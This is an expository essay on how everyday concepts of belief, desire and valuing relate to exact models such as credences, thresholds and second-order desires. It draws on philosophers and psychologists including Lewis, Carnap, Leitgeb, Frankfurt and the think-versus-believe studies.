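# Everyday concepts of value and belief, and exact models of human values

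## Folk psychology, and what it takes to make a concept exact

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behavior by their beliefs, desires, values and similar states of mind. For example, we say that a man ran for the bus because he wanted to catch it, or that a woman stays late at work because she cares about her career. Economists, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have built exact counterparts for some of these concepts. In their models, a belief becomes a probability, and a desire becomes a number attached to an outcome or a signal that a learning system is designed to accumulate. Researchers can compute with these numbers and check the predictions, which they can't do directly with the word "cares". It is much less clear how well the numbers match what people mean when they talk about human values.

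A smoker might value her health and more or less believe that smoking will harm her, yet want a cigarette and wish she didn't want it. Any competent English speaker understands this description at once, including the hedge "more or less" and the desire about a desire, which philosophers call a second-order desire. A friend who knew this much about her could guess more, for instance that she might ask him to hide the packet and later be cross with him for doing it.

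### Beliefs, desires and reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) distinguishes three things that philosophers call "folk psychology". The first is the capacity, also called mindreading, to predict behaviour, ascribe mental states to each other and explain behaviour by those states. The second is a theory of behaviour that, on one popular hypothesis, every human brain represents and uses for mindreading, much as speakers on Chomsky's view use a represented grammar. The third is a set of platitudes about the mind that ordinary people would accept, such as that people in pain usually try to make it stop. Simulation theorists believe in the capacity and the platitudes without believing that the brain represents such a theory. They hold that we read other minds by temporarily taking up the other person's perspective.

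The basic pattern is to explain an action by a desire and a belief. Someone did A because she wanted X and believed that doing A would bring X. When John predicts that Betty will stop at a red light, he may reason that she wants to be safe, that she believes stopping is safest, and that, other things being equal, people do what they believe will get them what they want. Or he may just know that most drivers stop at red lights. The philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that people mostly rely on such generalisations in cases like this, and that his colleagues have exaggerated how much people reason about minds. He may be right about traffic. Knowing that smokers mostly smoke is also enough to predict that a smoker will have a cigarette tonight, but it gives us no reason to expect that she might ask a friend to hide the packet.

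Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, meaning mental states whose content a that-clause can express, as in "she believes *that there are cigarettes in the drawer*" or "she wants it to be the case *that she has one*". An explanation of an action normally has to supply both the attitude and the proposition. If Jack writes to the mayor against the city's housing policy, it explains little to say that he had a desire without adding that he wanted the policy to change. The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explaining their own actions tend to cite a belief (Jack thought that the mayor would listen), while observers tend to cite a desire (he wanted to change the policy). "She values her health" contains no that-clause, and it is not obvious which one would express its content.

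The difference between belief and desire is usually called direction of fit. A belief should fit the world. If the smoker believes that the drawer holds a packet and the drawer is empty, her belief is wrong and she ought to drop it. With a desire, the natural response to a mismatch is to change the world. If she wants a packet in the drawer and finds none, she has made no mistake, and she would naturally go and buy one.

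Children take some years to learn that beliefs can be false. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologists Wimmer and Perner, a puppet called Maxi hides chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to the refrigerator. When asked where Maxi will look, children up to about four typically say the refrigerator, and those over five typically say the cupboard. The standard interpretation is that the younger children don't yet understand false beliefs, although some psychologists think they get the answer wrong for other reasons.

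### Lewis's recipe

So far we have illustrated and contrasted "belief" and "desire" without defining them. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to derive definitions from the platitudes. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, starts with a detective in a country house who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Among other details, the detective says that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and Z took delivery of a lead pipe. Nobody in the room has heard these names before, but by the end everyone understands that X is whoever did what the detective says X did. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did the things attributed to X, Y and Z, and no other trio did, then X is Plum.

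Words for mental states, Lewis suggests, mean what they would mean if somebody had introduced them in the same way. Collect the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and bodily responses cause one another. Keep those that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows. A miniature collection might have two lines:

1. Someone with a cigarette packet before her open eyes tends to believe that there are cigarettes to hand.
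2. Someone who believes that there are cigarettes to hand, and wants one, tends to reach for the packet.

Join the lines into one sentence, put a variable *x* in place of "believes" and *y* in place of "wants", and call the result T[*x*, *y*]. The definition then reads:

(belief, desire) = the one pair of states (*x*, *y*) such that T[*x*, *y*]

The right-hand side mentions packets, open eyes, reaching, and the causal relations among these and two unnamed states. It contains no mental words. Lewis had already set out the general method in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). He conceded there that one could call this an elimination of the defined terms, since a definition shows how to do without them, but he preferred to call it a vindication.

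Two lines are far too few. "Suspects" would satisfy *x* about as well as "believes", and "feels obliged to take" would satisfy *y* about as well as "wants". Only further platitudes can exclude such rivals, for instance that people who merely suspect something tend to check before they rely on it. The definition therefore needs many platitudes, and it defines "want" and "believe" together. Lewis accepts the consequence that mental terms either all name something or all name nothing. He requires only that most of the platitudes hold, so a few can be false. But if nothing in people comes close to filling the roles, the words name nothing. This leaves room for the view, held by some philosophers, that folk psychology is a false theory.

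The recipe faces quite serious objections. What ordinary people accept about the mind is an empirical matter, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, there is no evidence that Lewis did the studies. He also assumes that the platitudes concern causal roles. If people instead think of pain as essentially a feeling, only incidentally linked to wincing and aspirin, a definition by causal role would miss what they mean. Lewis later wrote that eliciting folk psychology takes more than gathering platitudes, because much of it is tacit, like grammar. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, adds that nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong in such a definition and which are further beliefs about the thing defined. He thinks this normally does no harm, since the competing definitions mostly pick out the same thing.

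In Lewis's template for a platitude, someone in so-and-so mental states who receives so-and-so stimuli tends "with so-and-so probability" to do so-and-so. Lewis can leave the blanks open because his argument only needs the roles to exist, but anyone building an exact model of how strongly the smoker wants her cigarette has to fill them in.

### Procedures and tests

One way to make a concept exact is to operationalise it, which means fixing a procedure (a measurement, test or computation) that settles when the concept applies and to what degree. The idea owes much to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke, so he had to ask what his pressure figures meant. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009). Taken strictly, this makes length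 several concepts. Measuring a table with a ruler and measuring the distance to the moon by timing light are different operations, so for Bridgman they define different concepts. The two may share a name as long as their results agree wherever both operations apply.

Psychologists adopted the idea enthusiastically. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, operationalised hunger as time since the last feeding. He did not deny that hunger is also a feeling, but he needed something he could control in an experiment. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) observe in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the tissues cannot accept elapsed time as equivalent to it, because elapsed time does not reflect how much energy the animal has spent. And if hunger is defined as time since the last feeding, nobody can ask whether that time is a good measure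 of hunger, because the definition makes it valid automatically.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted to keep that question open. They use "construct validity" to mean the degree to which evidence supports reading a test as a measure of an attribute for which no fully adequate standard exists. Their example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The investigator then finds that the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but show almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims. These results make ambition an unlikely explanation. The case for anxiety rests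 on how well the whole pattern matches what the theory of anxiety predicts, and no single finding defines anxiety.

This work is demanding. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers do it the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

### Replacing a concept

The logical empiricist Rudolf Carnap described a more openly revisionary way to make a concept exact, which he called explication. It replaces a vague concept with an exact one that serves the same purposes well enough. His 1950 book on the foundations of probability lists four criteria for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most of the uses that matter. It should be exact, with clear rules for its use. It should be fruitful, which Carnap explains as figuring in many general laws or theorems.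 And it should be simple, though simplicity counts only once the other three criteria are met.

An explication may depart from the everyday concept when that makes it more useful. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept served their research better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet", under which eight planets kept their status and Pluto lost it. Carnap concluded that an explication is never correct or incorrect, only better or worse for a purpose, and several explications of one everyday word can coexist.

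An explication can also bring out a distinction that ordinary speech blurs. Scientists say that evidence E "confirms" a hypothesis H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* shows how Carnap separated two meanings of this. The first is that P(H | E), the probability of H given E, exceeds some fixed threshold, and the second is only that it exceeds P(H), the prior probability of H. A medical test that raises the probability of a disease from 1 to 10 per cent confirms the diagnosis in the second sense but not, with any sensible threshold, in the first. Hempel had derived the absurd result that every statement confirms every other from principles that each seem plausible. He could do so because some of those principles hold for one sense and some for the other.

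The philosopher Peter Strawson doubted that any of this helps with philosophical problems. He wrote that someone puzzled by an everyday concept gains nothing from rules for a scientific one, since to supply them is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many such puzzles come from imprecise language and disappear once the language is made more precise. Who is right probably depends on the concept. The first example is one where the replacement went well.

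### What temperature gained and lost

Temperature is the standard example of an everyday concept made exact. People began with "warm", moved to "warmer than", and arrived at "25 degrees centigrade". At first they judged temperature by touch. According to Cronbach and Meehl, it was not obvious that a rising column of mercury measured hotness, but the column roughly matched what people felt, different observers agreed on the reading, and people found regularities that touch could not have shown them, such as a nearly constant melting point for each material. Eventually the kinetic theory explained why the mercury rises. By then, when touch and the thermometer disagreed, people took the thermometer to be right.

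Thermometers that all read 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling could still disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26, according to figures from the philosopher of science Hasok Chang reproduced in NYU lecture slides. Nobody could check which was right, because the only way to find the true temperature was with a thermometer. The physicist Victor Regnault required only that different instruments not give incompatible values for the same situation, and he favoured the type of thermometer that came closest to meeting this demand. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) stresses that this was not a final proof, since one could always vary another feature of the instrument, and at some point a trained judge had to decide that the agreement was good enough to build on.

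Lewis remarks in a footnote that belief relates people to propositions in the way that temperature relates objects to numbers. The parallel is encouraging, but temperature was easier to make exact because physics needed only a number on a single scale. What the scale left out was of little interest to physicists, such as the way a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature.

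In general, the more distinctions a concept allows, the harder it is to tie to one procedure. A procedure gives one reading per case, and it may give the same reading for two cases that people would describe differently. Each further distinction requires another procedure, and someone then has to decide what to do when the procedures disagree. This is only a tendency. The concept of temperature came to allow finer distinctions as it became exact, though only along one dimension, and Carnap's account of confirmation added a distinction. Even so, increasing the expressive power of a language or formalism, meaning the range of distinctions it can express, tends to make its concepts harder to measure.

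The smoker shows what can be lost when a concept is made exact. Suppose a researcher measures how much she wants cigarettes by the number she smokes in a day. A contented smoker with the same habit gets the same score, so the measure leaves out her wish not to want them. The researcher can add a second measure, such as what she would pay for a treatment that removed the craving. But she may well pay for the treatment in the morning and for a packet in the evening, and neither sum obviously measures how much she values her health. The researcher could drop the wish, as physicists dropped the feel of the railing, and keep an exact and useful concept of demand for cigarettes. That might be enough for a tax office, but Strawson's complaint would be fair if the question was what she values.

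## Belief and degrees of belief

To believe something, in the everyday sense, is to take it to be true. People can do this without thinking about it, as a woman who is asleep still believes that Paris is in France. We mostly report beliefs with a that-clause and treat them as on or off, so a smoker either believes that there are cigarettes in the drawer or doesn't. English also has many words for shades of belief, such as "suspect", "assume", "doubt" and "be sure", but they don't all mark points on a single scale of confidence. Someone who suspects that the shop is shut is less confident than someone who is sure of it. Someone who assumes that it is shut hasn't checked, and may be very confident or hardly confident at all.

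A degree of belief, also called a credence, is a person's confidence in a proposition as a number from 0 to 1. The numbers have to obey the rules of probability. Writing P(p) for the degree of belief in a proposition p, these are:

1. P(p) is never below 0.
2. P(p) = 1 if p is a logical truth, such as "it is raining or it is not raining".
3. If p and q cannot both be true, then P(p or q) = P(p) + P(q).

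It follows that P(not p) = 1 − P(p), so someone who is 0.7 confident of rain must be 0.3 confident that it will stay dry. Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, uses "probabilism" for the view that a person's levels of confidence ought to fit these rules. Researchers can ask people for the numbers or derive them from the bets people prefer.

Bayes' rule tells a person how to change a degree of belief in a hypothesis H on learning evidence E:

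P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the smoker is 0.5 confident that there is a packet in the drawer. She shakes the drawer and hears a rattle. She thinks a rattle has probability 0.9 if the packet is there and 0.3 if it isn't, since there are pens in the drawer too. The probability of a rattle is then P(E) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6, and her new degree of belief is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. Silence would have lowered it to 0.125. In everyday words we could say that the rattle makes the packet more likely, but we couldn't say by how much, or work out that silence would have changed her degree of belief more.

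### Believing as being confident enough

The obvious way to connect the everyday concept of belief with degrees of belief is to say that believing p is having a degree of belief in p above some threshold. Philosophers call this the threshold view, and the philosopher Richard Foley proposed it. Saying that someone believes p would then describe their degree of belief roughly, much as "hot" roughly describes a temperature. Foley inferred that it is rational to believe p exactly when it is rational to be confident enough of p, and he named this the Lockean thesis after some remarks of John Locke's. According to Silva, philosophers agree on little about the threshold except that it lies between 0.5 and 1. They disagree about whether it stays the same in every context.

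Suppose the threshold for belief is 0.99 and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so someone who knows the set-up believes of each ticket that it will lose. According to a principle philosophers call closure under conjunction, someone who rationally believes p and rationally believes q can rationally believe "p and q". By applying this principle repeatedly, she can combine her thousand beliefs into the belief that every ticket will lose. But she also knows that one ticket will win, so her beliefs contradict each other even though there is nothing wrong with her degrees of belief.

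Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removes the contradiction for this lottery, but not for one with 100,000 tickets. Only a threshold of 1 avoids it for every lottery, and that makes belief very rare. Someone who believes something to degree 1 would bet on it at any odds, and no evidence will lower her confidence if she updates by Bayes' rule.

Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, use versions of the lottery and preface paradoxes to examine how belief and degrees of belief are related. One might, for instance, offer a person larger and larger lotteries and note the size at which she is first willing to say that she believes her ticket will lose. If she says so at 200 tickets but not at 100, her threshold for belief is somewhere between 0.99 and 0.995. This would measure her threshold, provided that she has one and that it is the same for lottery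 tickets as for everything else.

The preface paradox is a reason to doubt the proviso. In the usual story, an author believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that the book is bound to contain a mistake. Silva replaces the book with 1,000 independent statements about what a woman did last year, each of which she clearly remembers. Suppose she is 0.995 confident of each. The probability that all of them are true is 0.995^1000, or about 0.007, so the probability that at least one is false is about 0.993. With a threshold of 0.99, she therefore believes each statement and also believes that at least one of them is false.

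Most people would find it natural for her to believe that she was in Lisbon. They are less comfortable saying that ticket 1 will lose, and tend to say that it will *almost certainly* lose. Yet the ticket is more likely to lose (0.999) than she is to have been in Lisbon (0.995). If these reactions are a guide to what people believe, then no probability threshold for belief can be right, because any threshold low enough to include her being in Lisbon also includes the ticket losing.

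### Three ways out

Many philosophers reply to both paradoxes by giving up closure under conjunction. A good reason to do so is that small risks add up. As Silva points out, if twelve independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all twelve are true is only about 0.28. With closure, someone could be entitled to believe a claim that she thinks is much more likely to be false than true.

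But ordinary reasoning consists largely of combining beliefs. A detective might be 0.995 confident of each of three things: that the door was locked, that only the butler had a key, and that nobody was already inside. If the three are independent, she is 0.990 confident of any two together and 0.985 confident of all three. With the threshold for belief at 0.99, she may believe any two together but not all three. No detective reasons like this, and if one did, we'd probably say she didn't quite believe the third thing.

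Giving up closure also doesn't explain the difference between Lisbon and the lottery. Silva discusses this as the problem of merely statistical evidence. Someone who knows only the odds has evidence that her ticket will very probably lose, but no other grounds for thinking it will, such as a memory, a perception or a good explanation. Many philosophers think that such evidence can justify very high confidence without justifying belief. Some respond by abandoning the threshold view altogether, holding that belief and confidence are different attitudes with different roles, so no level of confidence amounts to belief.

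In *The Stability Theory of Belief*, Leitgeb (2014) tries to keep closure, the probability rules and a threshold together. On his theory, a rational belief should survive new evidence. Let B be the conjunction of everything a person believes. B is stable if P(B | E) stays above one half for every E that is compatible with B and that she doesn't already rule out. If there are finitely many possibilities, we can test this by checking that each possibility B leaves open is more probable than all the possibilities B excludes put together.

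Suppose the smoker gives probability 0.45 to her packet being in the drawer, 0.35 to its being in her coat and 0.20 to its being lost. "It is in the drawer" fails the test, since 0.45 is less than 0.55, the probability that it is not in the drawer. "It is in the drawer or in the coat" passes, because both 0.45 and 0.35 are greater than 0.20. So she believes that the packet isn't lost but has no belief about whether it is in the drawer or her coat, which seems about right.

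The lottery has 1,000 possibilities, each with a probability of 0.001. If B rules out a win for even one ticket, the excluded possibility is as probable as each of those that remain, so B fails. She therefore believes that some ticket will win but doesn't believe of any particular ticket that it will lose, so her beliefs don't contradict each other. However, the result depends on how finely she divides up the possibilities. If she considers only "ticket 1 wins" and "ticket 1 loses", losing has a probability of 0.999 and winning has a probability of 0.001, so she believes that ticket 1 will lose.

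The preface case is a harder problem for the theory. If she considers every combination of true and false among her 1,000 statements, then to believe that she was in Lisbon she may leave open only combinations that are more probable than 0.005, the chance that she wasn't there. Only the combination in which all 1,000 statements are true meets this condition, with a probability of 0.0067, and it fails the test because the others have a total probability of 0.993. So she doesn't believe that she was in Lisbon, or any of the other 999 statements. She would have believed that she was in Lisbon if she had considered that statement alone. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life, and this example illustrates the concern.

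Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, reject an assumption behind both of these replies, that belief is a fairly demanding state. They argue that the everyday notion of belief is weak, and that someone can need less evidence to believe a thing than to assert it. "Believe" behaves like a word for a weak attitude in two ways. First, people can sensibly say "I believe it will rain, but I'm not sure", but not "I'm certain it will rain, but I'm not sure". Second, "she doesn't believe it will rain" normally conveys that she believes it will stay dry, whereas "she isn't certain that it will rain" does not.

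On the weak view, a person can believe something she considers less likely than not. Suppose a spectator gives the three horses in a race chances of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Asked which horse she thinks will win, she names the favourite, and this is an ordinary use of the word "think". No threshold of confidence can explain her answer, because if 0.45 is enough for belief then so is 0.55, and she would also have to believe that the favourite will lose. On the weak view, then, what she believes seems to depend on how the favourite compares with its rivals, and not only on how confident she is in it.

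Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that other ordinary expressions for belief fail the tests for weakness. "Convinced" looks like an example, since someone who isn't convinced that it will rain need not be convinced that it won't. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* argues that the view's defenders also face a problem when they apply their method to beliefs in conditionals, such as the belief that the match will go ahead if it rains. English speakers may have at least two notions of belief, a weak one that goes with "I think so" and a strong one that goes with "I'm convinced". If so, a single threshold could not match both, although each might still have its own explication.

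### Two descriptions of one fact

Besides the difficulties about how confident a believer has to be, there are difficulties about what she believes. Probability theory attaches numbers to sets of possibilities, so people who use it to model belief usually treat the content of a belief as the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. On this treatment, the content of the belief that it will rain tomorrow is the set of all worlds in which it rains tomorrow.

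A man whose doctor has told him to avoid sodium chloride doesn't know that it is table salt. He believes that there is salt in the soup but not that there is sodium chloride in it, so he eats the soup without worrying. This ordinary explanation of his behaviour depends on his having one belief and lacking the other. But salt is sodium chloride, and many philosophers hold that it could not have been anything else. If they are right, "there is salt in the soup" and "there is sodium chloride in the soup" are true in exactly the same possible worlds. In a model that assigns degrees of belief to sets of possible worlds, he must then have the same degree of belief in both.

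A modeller can avoid this problem by adding scenarios that couldn't really happen but that the man can't rule out, including some in which the soup contains salt and no sodium chloride. The two beliefs then have different contents and can have different probabilities. But somebody has to decide which impossible scenarios to include for each person. If the modeller includes all of them, the probability rules lose most of the constraints they place on beliefs, since there will be scenarios in which "p and q" is true and p is false.

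Without such additions, the rules require a person to be certain of every logical truth, however complicated, and never to be more confident of a claim than of anything that follows from it. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

Someone who hasn't tried to factor 2,021 might sensibly be 0.3 confident that it is prime, since about a third of the numbers of that size that don't end in an even digit or a 5 are prime. But 2,021 is 43 × 47 in every possible world, so the rules of probability require her degree of belief to be 0. If she then finds the factors, we'd say that she has learned something. Bayes' rule can't represent what she learned, because a coherent person would already have been certain that 2,021 isn't prime.

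The threshold view has the same problem. If p entails q, then q is at least as probable as p, so on this view anyone who believes p also believes everything that follows from it, including theorems that nobody has proved yet. But the view doesn't let the detective combine three of her beliefs. Real people tend to combine beliefs freely and miss most of the remote consequences. The probability rules may be fine as an ideal that reasoners should approach, but they are then a poor description of what any particular person believes.

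### When words and conduct diverge

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a white professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues, sincerely and well, that the races are equally intelligent. But in the classroom she is surprised when a black student makes a clever remark, and it takes more to persuade her that a black student is bright than that other students are. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no simple answer to whether she believes the races are equally intelligent. She has some of the dispositions we expect of a believer and lacks others, and once we have described them all, there is no further fact about whether she believes it.

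*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* pairs implicit bias of this kind with a less troubling case. A visitor walks onto a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon. She knows how strong the glass is and sincerely says she is in no danger, but she trembles, sweats and wants to get across as quickly as possible. On an intellectualist view, a person's assertions and conscious judgments determine what she believes, so the visitor believes she is safe. Some philosophers agree that she believes this and attribute the trembling to a separate, more automatic state called alief. Their explanation is quite convincing for the visitor, who did step onto the glass, but less so for the professor, whose reactions affect how she treats her students year after year.

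A modeller who wants to assign the professor a degree of belief has to choose a number. Suppose the professor says 0.97 when asked how confident she is, but 0.4 best fits her behaviour towards students. The two measures fail Bridgman's condition for sharing a name, since their results disagree. Averaging them gives about 0.7, which is the worst choice of the three, because a person with that degree of belief is unsure. She would hedge in seminars and want more evidence, and the professor does neither.

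A smoker who "more or less" believes that smoking will harm her might be about 70% confident of it, or she might agree at once when her doctor says so and then plan her retirement as if she had never heard it. Everyday speakers can leave the phrase vague until the difference matters, and then ask her. A single number would describe her belief correctly in the first case but would be misleading in the second.

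### Whether people use "think" and "believe" alike

Philosophers and psychologists generally treat "she thinks that p" and "she believes that p" as meaning the same thing. Developmental psychologists, for example, ask children where a puppet *thinks* the chocolate is and report the answers as evidence about false *beliefs*. In *Does “Think” Mean the Same Thing as “Believe”?*, Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen tested whether speakers of American English use the two words in the same way.

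They began with a collection of more than 520 million words of speech and writing, in which forms of "think" appear about six times as often as forms of "believe". Even so, "believe" appeared shortly before the phrase "that God is" 47 times and "think" only 13 times. Words such as "miracles" and "Allah" appeared after "believe that" much more often than expected by chance, while no religious word did after "think that".

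In the experiments that followed, participants filled a gap in sentences such as "Zane ___ that Jesus turned water into wine" and "Nick ___ that cassiterite is the chief source of tin". One group chose between the two verbs, and another could write any word they liked. For a third group, the researchers kept the that-clause the same and varied the story before it. In one story, Terry refuses aspirin for her headaches because her church teaches that prayer is the cure. In another, Kerry refuses it because she has often tried it and it never worked. In both cases, participants filled the gap in a sentence saying that she "___ that aspirin was not a cure".

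| Task | Participants | "Believe" in religious items | "Believe" in factual items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "think" or "believe" | 75 | 89% | 18% |
| Write any word | 80 | 51% | 8% |
| Same that-clause, different story | 69 | 74% | 38% |

When people had to choose between the verbs, they used "believe" about as often for obscure facts about tin as for the fact that George Washington was the first US president. If "believe" simply signaled less confidence, they should have used it more for the facts about tin. So the difference between the verbs isn't obviously one of degree, and a more finely graded scale of confidence wouldn't capture it.

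In *To Believe Is Not to Think*, Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann repeated the experiments in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, using the nearest pair of verbs in each local language. The pattern held in all five countries, both when 344 people chose between the verbs and when 388 wrote their own words. The result was weaker for the stories with identical endings, which 328 people completed. The difference was not significant in rural Ghana (p = 0.75) and only just significant in China and Vanuatu (p = 0.033 and 0.049). Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that the Ghanaian result may be an accident of the experiment, or that many people there hold their religious ideas in a more matter-of-fact way.

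Both teams conclude that religious belief and factual belief are different attitudes, and that ordinary speakers notice the difference. The evidence about word choice is strong, at least for American English, but it is weaker support for a difference in attitudes. Heiphetz and colleagues acknowledge that one could accept their linguistic finding without accepting that conclusion. *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024) argues that when religious people don't act or reason as believers normally do, the reason is often what they believe, not a special attitude towards it. This could be true of Terry. When she says that aspirin is not a cure, she may mean that it leaves the spiritual cause of her headaches untouched, which is surely not what Kerry means by the same words. Participants also chose "believe" in more than a third of the factual stories, so the words overlap a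 good deal.

If there are two attitudes, however, a degree of belief can represent only one of them. Terry and Kerry might both be 0.95 confident that aspirin won't cure their headaches. A single good experience with aspirin might change Kerry's mind, while Terry might have to give up part of her religion to change hers. Heiphetz and colleagues cite the historian of religion Wilfred Cantwell Smith, who says that "believe" meant something like "to hold dear" at the time of the King James Bible, and they think the modern word keeps some of that sense.

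## Valuing, wanting and caring in everyday talk

Everyday talk about what matters to people is at least as varied as everyday talk about what they believe. A person can have an urge to do something, want to do it, make it a goal, care about it, do it on principle or admire it as an ideal. They can also wish they wanted it more, or less, than they do. A formal model of motivation often represents all of these attitudes with one kind of number. We can see what such a model leaves out by looking for cases in which a person has one of these attitudes but not another, and the difference affects what they later do or feel.

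### From urges to ideals

A mourner at a funeral may have an urge to laugh without wanting to laugh at all. The urge comes at a particular moment and passes if he bites his lip, and he won't think afterwards that he missed a chance. Wants can be much calmer. The same man may have wanted to see Iceland for years without feeling anything about it on most days.

A man may want to spend the first week of July in Iceland and also want to spend it at his sister's house. He can reasonably want both, but it would be a mistake to make both his goals, because people plan for their goals and no plan will achieve both. A goal can also outlast the want behind it. A doctoral student who would be relieved to hear that her university had closed her department may still get up at six every morning to finish her thesis.

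Caring, unlike pursuing a goal, has no point at which it is complete. A campaign manager whose goal is to get his candidate elected has succeeded or failed once the votes are counted, and he moves on to the next client. A volunteer who cares about the candidate's cause will still be anxious while parliament debates it and angry if the candidate drops it. Saying that she cares partly means that her feelings depend on how the cause fares.

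People can act on principle even when they don't care much about the outcome. A man who dislikes a supermarket chain may still hand back the extra change its cashier gave him by mistake. Principles can also oppose what someone cares about deeply. A magistrate who loves her nephew may refuse on principle to hear his case. It would misdescribe her to say that the principle outweighed her affection, because loving him more would have given her more reason to refuse.

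If the man at the supermarket keeps the change once, he has broken his principle. A father who is fairly patient, and whose ideal is to be perfectly patient, falls short of his ideal every day but hasn't broken it. He may fall short of it for life without giving it up.

People also have attitudes toward their own wants, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. They may wish to like something they don't, as when a man bored by opera wishes he enjoyed it as his wife does.

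The noun "values" seems to cover cares, principles and ideals, and hardly ever urges. People use the verb more loosely. In *What are values?*, the psychologists Malle and Edmondson (2004) investigated ordinary people's concept of values, rather than researchers' definitions. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen takes their results to suggest that the difference between what someone values and what someone's values are confuses some people. In *Lovers of the Good* (2006), he gives the example that he values his parents, but they aren't among his values. An interviewer could therefore get quite different lists by asking "What do you value?" and "What are your values?". The first list might be full of people and places, and the second of words like "honesty".

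### Wanting to want

A parent wants to treat her child fairly, but sometimes she gets so frustrated that she also wants to scream at him. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) use this case in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* to distinguish wanting from valuing. She may have both desires, but it would be right to say that she values treating her child fairly and wrong to say that she values screaming at him. The strength of the desires can't explain this difference, since the desire to scream may well be the stronger one at the time.

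A natural suggestion is that she approves of one desire and not the other. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its best-known form in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), though he was writing about free will, not defining valuing. He imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates being an addict and wants to act on his desire to stay clean, while the other is happy as he is and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Write D(*x*) for "he wants *x*". Both men have D(drug), but only the unwilling addict has the second-order desire D(not D(drug)).

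A person can want to want something without valuing it, as another of Frankfurt's cases shows. A doctor who treats addicts thinks he would help them better if he knew what craving felt like. He wants to want the drug, so he has D(D(drug)), but he doesn't want to take it and would be alarmed if the craving ever led him to. He surely doesn't value the drug. Frankfurt therefore gave special importance to a narrower class of second-order desires, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one he acts on.

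It is harder to explain why anyone should stop at the second level. Suppose the smoker picked up her wish to be free of the craving from magazines about perfect bodies, and now wants to be rid of that wish too. She has D(smoke), D(not D(smoke)) and D(not D(not D(smoke))). She values not smoking if the second level determines what she values, but not if the highest level does, and a fourth level could reverse the answer again.

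Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one of her desires, which makes further questions about higher levels pointless. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that the levels are then unnecessary. A second-order desire is just another desire, and a person could care as little about whether it wins as she might about which of two cravings does. If decisive commitment gives a desire its authority, she could commit directly to a first-order desire. Kauppinen remarks that desires above the second level normally collapse back into second-order ones. That may be right, and it would limit how many levels real people reach, but it doesn't explain why the second level should have authority over the first.

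David Lewis used second-order desires to define both valuing and value. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By ideal conditions he means the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. A man who wonders whether there is value in a monk's life should imagine the cold chapel at four in the morning, the silent meals and the same forty faces until he dies, and then consider whether he wants to want that life. Lewis accepts that people may differ in their responses, in which case what counts as a value depends on who "we" are.

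But vivid imagination can corrupt people as well as inform them. Someone who imagines the pleasure of heroin in complete detail may come to want to want it. Lewis can answer that full acquaintance must include the withdrawal and the neglected friends. But she might imagine those just as vividly and still want to want heroin. On Lewis's definition she would then value heroin, and her response would count towards its being a value, though most people would say imagining all this had harmed her.

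Svavarsdóttir (2020) describes a view that keeps the role of imagination but treats valuing as a first-order attitude, one that grounds stable motives, emotions and habits of attention. On this view, people find out what has value for its own sake by getting clear about what a thing is like and noticing whether they respond to it with that attitude. This accounts better than Frankfurt's or Lewis's view for people who seldom think about their own desires. A farmer who works his land for fifty years, grieves over a flood and plants trees he won't live to see grown seems to value the land, even if he has never formed a desire about his desires.

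### Judging one's wants

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson proposed that evaluation is entirely separate from desire. A person's valuational system consists of what she judges, in a calm and honest moment, to make for a good and defensible life. Her motivational system consists of whatever moves her to act. The two overlap a good deal, because judging something worth doing normally gives her some desire to do it. But the parent's desire to scream belongs only to her motivational system, so when she screams against her better judgement, her own motives keep her from getting what she values.

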